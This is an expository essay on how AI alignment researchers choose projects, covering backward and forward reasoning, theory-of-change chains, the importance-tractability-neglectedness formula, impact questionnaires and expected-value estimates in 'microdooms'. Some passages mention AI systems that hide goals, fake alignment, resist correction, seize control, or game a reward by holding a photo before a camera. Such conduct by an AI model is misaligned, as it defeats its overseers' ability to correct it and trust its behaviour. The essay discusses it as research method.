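# Theory-of-impact reasoning in choosing alignment research projects

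## The problem of choosing a project and the two kinds of advice

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when the systems do not. Their work includes mathematics, experiments on language models, and studies of what happens inside trained models. Many of them want to lower the risk of a catastrophe in which a very capable AI system pursues goals that nobody wanted and people can no longer correct it. Dozens of projects bear on that aim in some way, and a newcomer has time for only a few.

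Newcomers to alignment research get two kinds of advice about choosing a project. One is to start from the outcome they want, a future without an AI catastrophe, and reason backward to something they could begin right away. The other is to follow up on something already at hand, such as a puzzling result or a technique that has begun to work.

### Why the choice is hard

The aim of alignment research is a long way from the daily work. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay by someone who works in AI safety, opens with an example. The writer wants to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, but is spending the day on a security form for the Australian government, some evaluation submissions and the essay itself.

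The systems that cause the most worry may also not exist yet. Cancer researchers can study tumours, whereas alignment researchers often study today's models to learn about later ones, which will be more capable and may have different designs. Nobody can be sure whether a finding will carry over until the later system arrives.

A company learns that its product is bad when customers stop buying it, but research meant to lower a risk has no comparable signal. Other researchers may cite a project, funders may renew it, and AI companies may even adopt its methods, while the risk stays the same or goes up. This is called hidden failure, where a project does not help and the people doing it do not notice. They may have picked a problem with little bearing on the risk, or a solution that would not solve the problem however well they carried it out. Colleagues will usually spot sloppy work, but they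 are less likely to spot a mistaken assumption that they share.

Research can also fail to have an impact for more ordinary reasons. *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, a set of workshop slides, lists research that is accurate and clearly written but isn't relevant to any important decision, and research that is relevant but never reaches the people making the decision.

### The terms, and one project seen three ways

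A theory of impact is an explicit account of how a piece of work would lead, step by step, to a better outcome. "Theory of change" is an older name for it. Backchaining means choosing work by starting from the desired outcome and asking repeatedly what would have to happen first. It is also called "backwards mapping" or "backward induction" on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

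Forward-chaining means starting from a technique, result or opening that looks promising and considering its use later. Curiosity-driven research is similar, but researchers choose the next step by what puzzles them, and a puzzle can be absorbing without being otherwise promising.

Take a small imaginary project: two weeks spent writing questions that measure whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use.

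A researcher who backchains might start from the goal that no company releases a dangerous model. Somebody then has to notice the danger before release. Companies look for danger by testing, so the tests have to predict how the model will behave after release. They will predict badly if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Somebody therefore needs to measure whether models recognise tests, and the researcher might write a set of questions as a first attempt.

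A researcher who forward-chains might ask a new model a question on a whim and get an answer that mentions an evaluation. Twenty variations of the question get much the same answer. The results come quickly and nobody seems to have measured the effect, so the researcher keeps going and expects to find a use for the measurements later.

Someone driven by curiosity sees the same answer and wonders what led the model to give it. After three days they drop the question set and spend the rest of the two weeks finding out which words in the prompt change the answer. That work may turn out to be more important than the original project, or it may not matter to anyone.

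The three researchers might be hard to tell apart for the first few days, but their choices differ when something goes wrong. If the questions turn out to measure nothing stable, the backchainer looks for another route to trustworthy tests, while the forward-chainer looks for something else that works. The curious researcher may well become more interested in the instability than in the questions.

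A project is tractable if a given amount of effort is likely to yield progress. This one looks tractable because each experiment takes minutes. A project's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another team would have published an equally good set of questions two months later, the counterfactual impact is that people get the questions two months earlier. A project can have a sound theory of impact and still have very little counterfactual impact.

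### Where the ideas come from

Working backward is an old method in mathematics. Greek tradition credited it to Plato, and the geometer Pappus left a description of it. Polya, in *How to solve it*, a handbook of problem-solving that came out in 1945, explains the method with a puzzle. Someone at a river has a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail and wants exactly six quarts of water. Most people fill and empty the pails, start again when that fails, and may hit on the answer by accident. Polya begins at the end, with six quarts standing in the large pail:

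- The large pail could hold six quarts if it had been full and someone had poured out exactly three.
- Someone could pour out exactly three if the small pail already held one quart, leaving room for three more.
- One quart is what remains in the large pail after filling it and pouring off four quarts twice.

The solver then carries out the steps in the opposite order. Polya thinks anybody with common sense can work backward, but he also describes a psychological resistance to it, because the solver has to move away from the goal and think through the steps in reverse.

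He does not offer working backward as a substitute for trying things out. He writes that the one-quart trick is hard to find unless the solver has met it before, perhaps by accident while playing around with the pails. The backward reasoning therefore ends at a step the solver already knows from trying moves forward. The puzzle is also far easier than alignment in ways that suit the method, since its goal is exact, only a few moves are possible, and anyone can check the answer in a minute.

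The phrase "theory of change" became popular through the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Weiss asked how to evaluate large schemes for poor neighbourhoods, whose effects were hard to measure and even harder to explain. She proposed that evaluators first write down, in as much detail as possible, the assumptions about how a programme would work, and then collect data on each one. Her simple example is job training for disadvantaged young people, which she splits into fifteen small steps. The young people have to hear of the course, sign up, keep attending, learn the skills, look for work, find that there are jobs in the area, impress an employer, stay in the job, and so on.

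Seeing all the steps makes it less surprising that such programmes achieve so little. Weiss estimates that in the best cases they raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. As a rough illustration, if nine in ten young people got through each of the fifteen steps, and the steps were independent, only about one in five would finish. She also points out that the whole chain assumes young people lack work because they lack skills and habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even perfect teaching will not raise employment.

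Her evaluators could count who attended and who found work. Alignment researchers use the same kind of chain to choose a project before it starts, and they usually can't yet observe the last links. They can still check the early links and find the leaps of faith. Weiss reports that some programme developers found spelling out their assumptions as valuable as the evaluation that followed.

Hamming (2008) asks for much the same thing more bluntly. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk, he recalls his years as a mathematician at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He began eating lunch with the chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why, if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, they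 were doing it at Bell Labs, and after that he had to find another table to eat at.

One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming months later that he had thought about the question all summer and was glad he had. Hamming notes that he never heard of the other chemists again, but that McCall went on to head the department and join the National Academy of Engineering. This is weak evidence for a way of choosing projects, because McCall also said he had not changed his research.

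Hamming calls a problem important only if someone has a "reasonable attack" on it, so tractability is part of his definition. He excludes time travel, teleportation and antigravity for this reason, even though they would have enormous consequences. He adds that most great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. This habit combines both kinds of advice, because the scientists choose their problems by thinking about what matters but act when an unplanned opening appears.

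Effective altruism turned similar thoughts into a formula. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 to compare the causes that a charitable funder might support, by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the three words definitions that multiply together:

good done per extra person = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra person)

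The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The middle units cancel, leaving the quantity that someone choosing a career wants to know. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses tractability as a question: if the resources for this problem doubled, what fraction of it would we expect to solve? Neglectedness depends on how many resources the problem already has. One more researcher is a 5 percent increase in a field of twenty people and a 0.1 percent increase in a field of a thousand.

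Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, illustrates neglect by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but receives roughly a hundred times as much research money each year. The funder will still enter a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

The formula compares whole problems, and it fits problems where each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. A single research project often does not follow this pattern. For example, half a proof may be worth nothing until someone completes it. The three words are probably more useful as a checklist than as a calculation when choosing between projects.

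### Two ends of a range

Backchaining is meant to prevent the streetlight effect, where researchers work where progress is easy to see instead of where the important problem lies. Forward-chaining and curiosity are meant to prevent premature narrowing, or discarding directions before anyone knows enough to judge them. Since a researcher can make both mistakes, few people have reason to follow either kind of advice all the time.

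The workshop slides *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research* place projects on two separate scales, one from backward to forward and the other from foreseeable to curiosity-driven. According to the slides, the best position varies by person and project, and a mix is often best. They tentatively suggest that researchers should move over time from the backward and foreseeable ends toward the forward and curiosity-driven ends, perhaps because a sense of what is promising improves with practice.

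Researchers often combine the two approaches, reasoning backward from the goal to choose a topic and working forward from quick experiments to choose a method. In the imaginary project, the researcher could settle on trustworthy tests by backchaining, then spend a few afternoons trying direct questions, disguised tests and measurements from inside the model, and keep whichever gives a clear signal. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes some of his own projects in roughly these terms. This approach limits how far the work can drift from its purpose, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which technique will succeed. It still depends on choosing the right topic, and the experiments don't help with that choice.

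### What could count as evidence

The most direct test of the two kinds of advice would be to randomly assign alignment researchers to one way of choosing projects, then compare what they had achieved after some years. This would require many willing researchers and an agreed measure of how much each result had lowered the risk. No such measure exists, which is why hidden failure is a problem. People who argue for either kind of advice mostly rely on less direct evidence.

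Formal models and computer experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. A programmer can run two kinds of search thousands of times, one aimed at a fixed goal and one that follows whatever is new, and see which gets further. But the programmer also designs the space of possible discoveries, and that choice may affect the result more than the search method does.

Researchers' own accounts are useful because they come from people who faced the actual choice. But they come mostly from people whose choices turned out well, and people tend to remember their path as more direct than it was. When Hamming reported that great scientists find the struggle worth it, he called his evidence "a biased sample" because he had never dared to ask the people who did no great work.

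Histories of particular results can draw on papers and letters from the time, so they depend less on memory. But people write about the odd question that led to a famous discovery, and seldom about the many equally odd questions that led nowhere, so even an accurate history cannot show how often the method behind the discovery succeeds.

Records of science funding cover thousands of projects and include the failures, or at least more of them. The outcomes recorded are papers, citations, patents and prizes, but a heavily cited alignment paper may still be a hidden failure. A funder that gives scientists more freedom may also choose different scientists, pay them more and wait longer for results, which makes it hard to attribute their results to the freedom alone.

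## Writing out the steps from a project to lower risk

Someone who has to choose a project this month can't wait for better evidence about methods, but they can write down, step by step, how the project would lower the risk and look for a step they don't believe. The essayist who spent the day on an Australian security form recommends this exercise. Five minutes should be enough to tell whether someone already has a clear path in mind, though finding one may take longer.

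### From an outcome to a day's work

The essayist starts with the desired outcome, lower odds that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essayist then picks a critical path, the steps that must succeed for that outcome to happen, and sees two options. The first is to raise the chance that somebody builds superintelligence safely, and the second is to lower the chance that somebody builds it unsafely. Ambitious alignment research, such as mathematical work on what an agent is, serves the first path. Governance serves the second, as does AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AI models even if they are untrustworthy. The essayist drops any project that is unlikely to help with either path before spending time on its details.

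Then come the steps. Suppose a researcher is thinking of joining the team that tests for biological risk at an AI company, for instance by measuring whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The story runs roughly like this:

1. Evaluations give people information about how safe a model is. They don't make it safer, so the job can only help by preventing unsafe superintelligence.
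2. For the information to matter, somebody has to face a critical decision, either about regulation or about training or releasing a model that the tests have flagged.
3. A company is more likely to listen to its own evaluators than to outsiders, so the researcher should work inside one.
4. Biological risk is worrying enough that the company might hold back a model, or slow down, because of a bad result.
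5. This particular evaluation adds something real to what the company knows about the threat.
6. It therefore makes sense to join the team and work on this evaluation.

The researcher then asks whether each step on the list is realistic. Some people attach a probability to every step, but a plain "yes", "no" or "not sure" is enough to find the weak ones.

Step 4 matters most. The other steps get good information to the people who decide, but if those people would release the model anyway, even a flawless evaluation changes nothing. The essayist sees good reason to take the job if the company has a reasonable chance of slowing down or adding safeguards because of its evaluators' results, and much less reason otherwise. An applicant can look into this, perhaps by asking whether the company has ever delayed a release because of a test. Step 3 also looks weaker if step 4 fails, because a company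 that ignores bad results may keep them quiet too. In that case, an outside evaluator who can warn a regulator might do more good.

Once in the job, the researcher doesn't have to go through every step for each new evaluation. They can ask whether the evaluation would add to what is known about the threat, and return to the earlier steps now and then.

A similar story about cheaper ways to monitor AI models depends mainly on adoption. Good monitoring lets people get useful work from more capable models before the models become too dangerous, but only if AI companies use it, and they are more likely to use it if it is cheap. So besides running experiments, the researcher has to join an interested company or publicise the work until companies notice.

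### Why so much detail

A story like this is a poor forecast. Each added detail makes it less likely to come true, because more things have to happen. "The company delays a model after a safety test" is more likely than "the company delays a model after a pathogen test by its own team". People often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

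The researcher writes the story to find out whether any route leads from the project to lower risk, and one believable route is enough to show that, even if events don't end up following it. The route has to be specific before anyone can find a gap in it. Few people would disagree that evaluations inform decisions, but if the story is that a certain executive will hold back a certain model because of a certain result, a friend who knows the company can say whether that sounds likely. Failing to come up with even one story is a bad sign, although the researcher may just not know enough about how companies make decisions.

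A believable story doesn't show that the project is the best one available. The essayist's example is talking to friends and family about extinction risk. Avoiding superintelligence requires international coordination, which requires politicians, who pay some attention to the public. The public is more likely to support something it has heard about, and friends and family are part of the public. The essayist finds this chain entirely sound, but asks whether contacting a local representative or reaching a larger audience online would do more.

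One rough way to compare such options is to picture an archery target. If the aim is a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre, their closest advisers are in the next ring, and the policy writers those advisers read are in the ring after that. The essayist guesses that each ring outward has five to ten times less impact. Someone three rings out would have 125 to 1,000 times less impact than a president, and would need to reach many people to make up for it. Most people can't choose their ring freely, but the comparison weighs closeness to the decision against the number of people reached, which a single chain omits.

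A single chain also omits counterfactual impact. The evaluator's six steps would be the same even if five equally good people had applied for the job.

### Starting from the disaster

Some alignment researchers reverse the method and start with a story of failure. Suppose a bomb is about to go off near a crowd. Someone who backchains from safety might decide to defuse it, realise they don't know how, and conclude that they should take a class in bomb disposal, which there is no time for. They have settled on one path too early. Someone who instead asks why the explosion would hurt people finds a chain of causes. The timer reaches zero, current flows from the battery to the explosive, and fragments fly into a crowd that has nothing to shield it. Breaking any one link would prevent the harm, so this person could move the crowd or put up a barrier without knowing anything about bombs.

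A common argument that AI could be catastrophic has similar steps. People build AIs far more intelligent than themselves. The AIs pursue large, long-term goals. Those goals differ from what people want, because human values are complicated and hard to instil. The AIs then use their superior intelligence and technology to gain control.

The first step looks hard to prevent because there is so much money in building such AIs, so a researcher might focus on the claims about goals. If training produces goal-seeking AIs because seeking goals helps with many tasks, the researcher could look for tasks where it doesn't help, which may include predicting data. If complicated values are hard to instil because any small error ruins the result, the researcher could look for ways to make small errors harmless. One existing line of work on this is corrigibility, the study of AIs that let people correct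 them.

The main attraction of starting from a failure story is that people often find it easier to be specific about how things go wrong than about how they go right. This approach works best for someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine unless a particular thing happens. Someone who expects disaster by default should take little comfort from preventing one failure, just as a programmer who finds no bug in ten lines of a thousand-line program has learned little about the other 990. A persuasive story can also describe the wrong mechanism. A researcher who fears a ghost in the machine that rewrites its own code might build safeguards against rewriting and leave the real danger untouched.

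One theorist works almost entirely by telling such stories. The theorist proposes a way of training AI, then looks for any plausible story in which the training produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If there is one, the proposal has to change. In one of these stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating atoms, which left people no way to read off the things they cared about. More detail showed that this was impossible, because the AI's own computer was part of the world and would have had to simulate itself. Adding detail was still useful because it left a milder, more believable story, in which the AI's concepts were only finer-grained or stranger than human ones.

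adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, describes a narrower test that he learned from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Local search means improving something through small changes, which is how developers train most AI systems. Given a feared behaviour, the researcher asks how that kind of training could produce it. People otherwise tend to imagine how they themselves would cheat, which may have little to do with what training finds.

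adamShimi's example is a system with a camera that gets a better score the longer his friend Tom smiles. It could cheat by holding a photograph of Tom smiling in front of the lens. Once it does, small changes in its behaviour lower the score, so training will tend to preserve the trick. Keeping a real person smiling is also far more complicated. adamShimi concludes that this sort of cheating should happen often, and notes that researchers have collected many real examples. His argument explains less well how training would find the trick in the first place, since moving the photograph only partway to the lens doesn't improve the score.

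If a researcher can't find a route from training to the feared behaviour, they may have missed it, or the behaviour may be improbable without a very different kind of learning algorithm. Asking for such a route also makes no sense for some problems, such as the fact that no AI's model of the world will contain all of reality. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that the technique had helped him notice several confused concepts. Someone choosing a project can use it to check their threat model, the account of how an AI system would cause harm. The other steps from the project to lower risk matter little if that account is wrong.

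### Questions to ask about a project

Dane Sherburn drew up a shorter test, *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, while he was a scholar at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Many of its questions are practical, such as how soon the first feedback will arrive, whether a mentor could help, and how easy it would be to leave the project if something better came along.

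He judges a project's impact by asking whether he can tell himself a believable story in which it reduces the risk. He suggests it would be even better to have a rough model of how many "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, the project would avert. One commenter doubted that a solo project could avert even one, and recalled an estimate that people should spend up to about $100 million to lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or about $1 million per microdoom. Averting a thousandth of a microdoom would still save eight of the people alive today, on average. Another commenter reasonably asked what a believable story looks like, since the heuristic depends on the researcher's own standard of belief.

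Sherburn's question about the research approach is easier to answer honestly. He imagines the possible results and asks whether any would change his mind. Suppose the researcher in the imaginary project is already sure that the model recognises tests, and would blame the questions if the results suggested otherwise. Then no result would teach them anything. They could fix this by measuring something they don't know, such as whether the model behaves differently once it recognises a test. A researcher can ask Sherburn's question before running anything and see within weeks whether they answered it truthfully, whereas the story about impact may take years to check.

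Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a questionnaire of fifteen items for researchers to fill in about a paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. They warn that no single answer settles whether a paper helps. These are some of the main questions, with the reasons for them:

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
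| Which hazards or failures does the work affect directly? | Authors have to name the threat |
| Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Accidents usually have many causes |
| In what future scenario could the work prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | Research can be useful without having any chance of preventing a catastrophe |
| Do the findings rest on strong assumptions, or lack a test on leading models? | Fragile findings are less likely to influence how people build AI |
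| Does the approach cost a lot in capability or economic value? | Companies under competitive pressure may not use it unless regulation requires it |
| How might the work speed up AI capabilities or bring the risk closer? | Authors have to look for drawbacks in their own work |

Six of the fifteen questions are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous in other ways. Writing out the steps from project to outcome may not reveal this, because every step may be true while the project does harm in a way the steps don't cover.

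Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to demanding a direct link from every project to a specific failure. They borrow from the study of industrial accidents, where investigators used to trace a failure back to one root cause. Complex systems have feedback loops and many simultaneous causes, so tracing a single chain misses many of those causes. A company's attitude to safety and the cost of its safety features may matter a great deal without being the cause of any particular accident.

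This is a good objection to accepting only straight chains, but accepting it makes the test much easier to pass, because almost any decent paper might improve safety culture a little. The evaluator's method can partly solve this problem, since a researcher can also explain an indirect effect in specific terms. For example, a researcher who builds a benchmark to improve safety culture can write down who will use it and what they will do differently.

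In one completed questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika consider adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. An advanced AI that pursues a faulty measure of what people want would look for flaws in the measure much as an attacker looks for flaws in a model, so techniques that resist attackers might help. Their answers also show where this reasoning might fail. They concede that the form of robustness in the paper may not carry over. They also tick the warning about competitive pressure, because adversarial training costs more and makes image classifiers less accurate, and most classifiers in practical use don't use it.

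In the questionnaire appended to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), the answer about indirect effects is that the work could improve decision making and so lower the risk of a conflict that would speed up the use of AI in weapons. All of this is possible, but the answer is hard to criticise because it leaves out who would use the forecasts and for which decision.

### When the project comes first

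By the time someone fills in a questionnaire for a finished paper, the answers can't affect the choice of project. Hendrycks and Mazeika give sample answers for five papers that they believe reduce the risk, including at least two of their own. One of those two introduced a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Asked how the work might speed up capabilities, they mention that they had made a popular software library generate text faster. They leave the box for general capabilities unticked because other tools already gave similar speed, which may well be right, but they were assessing their own work.

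The main weakness of writing out the steps is that people can do it for a project they have already chosen. Someone who likes a technique will usually find a way to connect it to preventing a catastrophe. Science funders who ask applicants to state the expected impact of their research have the same problem.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, explains what is wrong with such an argument. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign in its favour. The signs may all be real, but the arguer's conclusion depended on who paid, so it tells a reader nothing about where the diamond is. Likewise, if a researcher would have written a favourable story about any project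 they liked, the existence of the story is no evidence that the project will help.

The forum user gRR replied, in *Against the Bottom Line*, that nobody can reason without a conclusion in mind. In gRR's account, people reach a conclusion by intuition, then find reasons for it, and then check those reasons. Bias does harm at the checking stage, when people stop too early or look for better arguments only on the side they prefer. Commenters answered that a conclusion isn't really the bottom line if the checking can still overturn it, and gRR accepted this. Whether checking can overturn the conclusion is a more useful standard for research, where an attractive idea often comes first. Researchers can ask whether writing out the steps has ever made them drop a project; if it never has, the exercise may not be affecting their choices.

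Another warning sign is a surprising coincidence, such as a researcher finding that a technique they loved before hearing about AI risk is also the best way to reduce it. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines Oliver, who has argued that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. Even when two qualities tend to go together, the top performer on one is seldom the top performer on the other. The tennis players with the fastest serves, for example, are not the best players.

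Even if they are biased, they could still be right. Believing that a favourite technique is useful is also much less suspicious than believing it is the best thing to work on. Lewis admits he has made this kind of argument himself, for charities that fight global poverty.

The story is also easier to distort when it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the alignment community, describes "extremely motivated reasoning" about this, especially inside companies building advanced AI. Employees could deceive themselves and others about their motives by imagining how much worse things would be without their project. Outsiders can hardly check a charge about motives, but the evaluator's story is open to the same reasoning, because anyone can say that a less careful person would otherwise have the job.

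The proposed safeguards are based on argument and personal experience. One commenter on gRR's post recommends noticing the moment before accepting a conclusion and writing down the case for the alternatives too. He did this when he and his start-up co-founder were deciding whether to change their product. Another commenter picked one side of a hard decision almost at random, spent hours defending it to imaginary friends and relatives, and chose the other side after finding the first too hard to defend. A researcher choosing between two projects could similarly write a story for each before starting either. Another suggestion is to have the argument checked by people who would like it to be wrong. For the evaluator, that might be someone who left an AI company because it ignored its tests.

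In BlueDot Impact's free course project, *Personal Theory of Impact*, participants spend at least twenty hours over two weeks. They write one or two pages on what they would work on full-time for six months, and why. They also keep a log of who they spoke to, what they tried, and what they learned from each. The log makes it harder to pretend that people in the field have tested a plan when nobody else has seen it.

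Talking to people in the field has its own risk, because many of them work for AI companies or hope to. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* warns that commercial incentives steer idealistic people toward safety work that also makes AI more capable. It advises them to form their own views away from such pressure before backchaining. Researchers can follow this advice and still consult people in the field if they write a first version of the story alone, mark the step they trust least, and then take the draft to people who know about that step.

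## Which futures a result matters in

People in the field can tell a researcher whether a project's story is believable, but two believable projects may still differ greatly in how much good they do. To compare them, the researcher has to estimate how likely each story is to come true and how far the risk would fall if it did. Both depend on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

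### Adding up the futures

One way to compare projects is by expected value. The researcher lists the futures that seem possible, multiplies three numbers for each one, and adds up the results:

value of a project = sum over all futures of (probability of the future) × (chance that the project succeeds there) × (fall in risk if it succeeds, compared with no project)

This invented example has three futures. In the easy future, current training methods nearly always produce AI systems that do what people want. In the middle future, the methods need some help, and in the hard future, they fail in ways that are difficult to notice. Project A, which improves a current method, has a 50% chance of success. Project B, which looks for a new method, has a 10% chance. Reductions in risk are given in percentage points.

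| | Easy future | Middle future | Hard future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fall in risk if A succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fall in risk if B succeeds | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Project A is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 percentage points in the easy future and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015 in the middle one, for a total of 0.040. Project B is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006 in the middle future and 0.2 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.020 in the hard one, for a total of 0.026. On these numbers, the researcher should choose A.

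A more pessimistic colleague might give the three futures probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Project A is then worth 0.025 and project B is worth 0.056, so the colleague should choose B. The two of them disagree only about how hard alignment is likely to be.

Neither of them needs an exact probability. If the middle future stays at 0.3, the projects tie when the hard future has a probability of about 0.29. Someone who puts it at 0.05 can choose A. Someone who can't say whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.4 should treat the projects as roughly equal and choose on other grounds, such as which one they would do better.

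### Leaving some futures out

A researcher comparing projects can ignore any future that none of them would change, because it adds zero to every project's total. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a list of open problems from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, begins with a similar idea. The team thinks its research matters in futures with a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI, and expects AI to have already transformed the world in those futures.

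This changes which problems look useful. Developers already measured whether a chatbot was pleasant, refused harmful requests and avoided toxic text. The team considered these measurements enough for the chatbots of the time, but future systems may act in high-stakes settings that nobody anticipated. The team therefore asks for ways to detect whether a model hides its goals or pretends to be better aligned than it is.

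Some of the suggested work matters only in some futures. Anthropic recommends AI control for models that could cause a catastrophe if released without safeguards, but couldn't get around the safeguards of a careful developer. Weaker models don't need it, and it would fail with much stronger ones. The value of work on control therefore depends partly on how long AI development stays in that range of capability.

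Researchers can easily misuse this shortcut by leaving out different futures for different projects. In the invented example, A makes a difference in futures with a total probability of 0.8, and B in futures with a total probability of 0.5. A researcher who looks only at the futures where each project matters would divide 0.040 by 0.8 to get 0.050 for A, and 0.026 by 0.5 to get 0.052 for B, which makes B look slightly better. This is a mistake because it compares how much each project would do if it mattered without accounting for how likely it is to matter.

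Yudkowsky criticised a more tempting version of the same mistake in a post about "death with dignity", published on April Fool's Day in 2022. Someone whose plan can work only if AI progress is slow may decide to assume slow progress, on the grounds that otherwise everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky thinks good luck, if it comes, will probably come from some unknown error in his picture of the world. The best preparation is therefore to work on the situation people expect, because someone who has been planning for an imaginary one will be badly placed to use the luck.

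Each additional assumption like this makes a plan less likely to apply. If a plan needs three, each independent of the others and with a 20 percent chance of being true, it has less than a 1 percent chance of applying.

Convenient assumptions are understandable, because they may at least keep someone working who would otherwise give up. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of the post, describes someone who cares about humanity surviving but thinks nothing they can do has a decent chance of helping. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) People in that position often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best small chance.

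*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, borrows its advice from the card game Magic. An "out" is a draw that would still win a game the player is losing. A good player who is behind knows they will lose in most of the ways the game could go, but keeps playing and watches for outs. The reply concedes that this attitude might encourage the assumptions Yudkowsky warns about.

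One commenter thought the comparison failed because researchers, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs, so someone who plays for the one out they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another imagined a person who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be valuable. As evidence mounts that it won't work, they can't bring themselves to give up and switch to flying cars.

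A card player is right to ignore draws that lose however they play. Similarly, a researcher can ignore futures in which no project would help, but not those in which their own project fails and another might succeed. If AI progress turns out to be fast, a plan that assumed slow progress is worthless, but another project might still have helped.

### Long chains

The chance of success in the formula usually covers several steps that must all succeed. If a project needs five steps and each has a 70 percent chance, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. Weiss's job-training programme had the same problem, with fifteen steps.

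This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose all five would have to happen inside one AI company, and each has a 90 percent chance if the company takes safety seriously and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. If both kinds of company are equally likely, each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 31 percent. It also makes sense to find out which kind of company it is before starting, since the chance of all five is 59 percent at the first kind and 3 percent at the second.

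A project may also have several routes to an effect. Three independent routes with a 17 percent chance each give about a 42 percent chance that at least one works. Here correlation lowers the chance of success. If all three need the same company to adopt the method, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure may be closer to 17 percent than to 42.

So a low product of the steps' probabilities isn't a good reason to drop a project until the researcher has asked what the steps have in common and whether the project could have an impact by another route.

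### Counting in microdooms

*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* suggests counting microdooms, which are one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe. In the invented example, project A is worth 400 microdooms and project B is worth 260. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an EA Forum post, estimates the value of one additional career in the field. It uses three models it calls extremely naive and assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20 percent.

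- **Diminishing returns.** The benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling of the field helps equally. If 350 people work in the field and 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, one more person averts 49 microdooms. With 3,500 people already in the field, the figure would be about 5.
- **Steady growth.** If going from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and everyone adds the same amount, each person averts 10.
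- **Unequal impact.** If the 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points between them, and a tenth of them account for 90 percent of that, the median person averts 31 and the average is 286. The average is higher than the figure for someone at the 90th percentile.

The figure of 286 comes from dividing the field's total effect by the number of people in it. One more person will usually add less than that, because others have probably taken the best projects already.

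By these estimates, the invented example seems generous, since project A would do as much as about thirteen median careers. If 31 microdooms are spread over a thirty-year career, a year's work averts about one and a three-month project about a quarter of one. This is consistent with the view of one of Sherburn's commenters, who doubted that a solo project would avert even one microdoom.

The post values a microdoom at $40 million. That is the cost of saving 8,000 present-day lives at $5,000 each, which is roughly what the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell need to save one life. Sherburn's commenter recalled an estimate of about $1 million, so the two figures differ by a factor of forty even before considering what a particular project would achieve.

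Commenters on the post raised other doubts. One cited Holden Karnofsky, who argued while he was at GiveWell that nobody should take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. GiveWell can check its estimates against patient outcomes and still finds them hard to get right, so the commenter trusted estimates about AI much less. Another pointed out that most papers have little influence, that someone else might have produced the same result later, and that most work soon fades. A third noticed that the unequal-impact model gives the same answer whether the ideal workforce is 100,000 or 10 million.

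The unit lets two people compare projects by how much each lowers the risk, even if they disagree about whether the future could hold 10²⁰ people or 10⁴⁰. But if one of them expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer than the other does, they may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next few years and still differ by a factor of a hundred on how many microdooms it averts.

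Estimates this rough are probably good enough to distinguish two projects that differ by a factor of a thousand, but not two that differ by a factor of two. A large total by itself is also little help in choosing what to work on, because the rival project's total may be large too.

### When a success brings release forward

The last term in the formula compares a success with what would have happened without the project. Most of the examples so far assume that a success lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Some researchers think a successful safety project can raise the risk by leading companies to release dangerous systems sooner.

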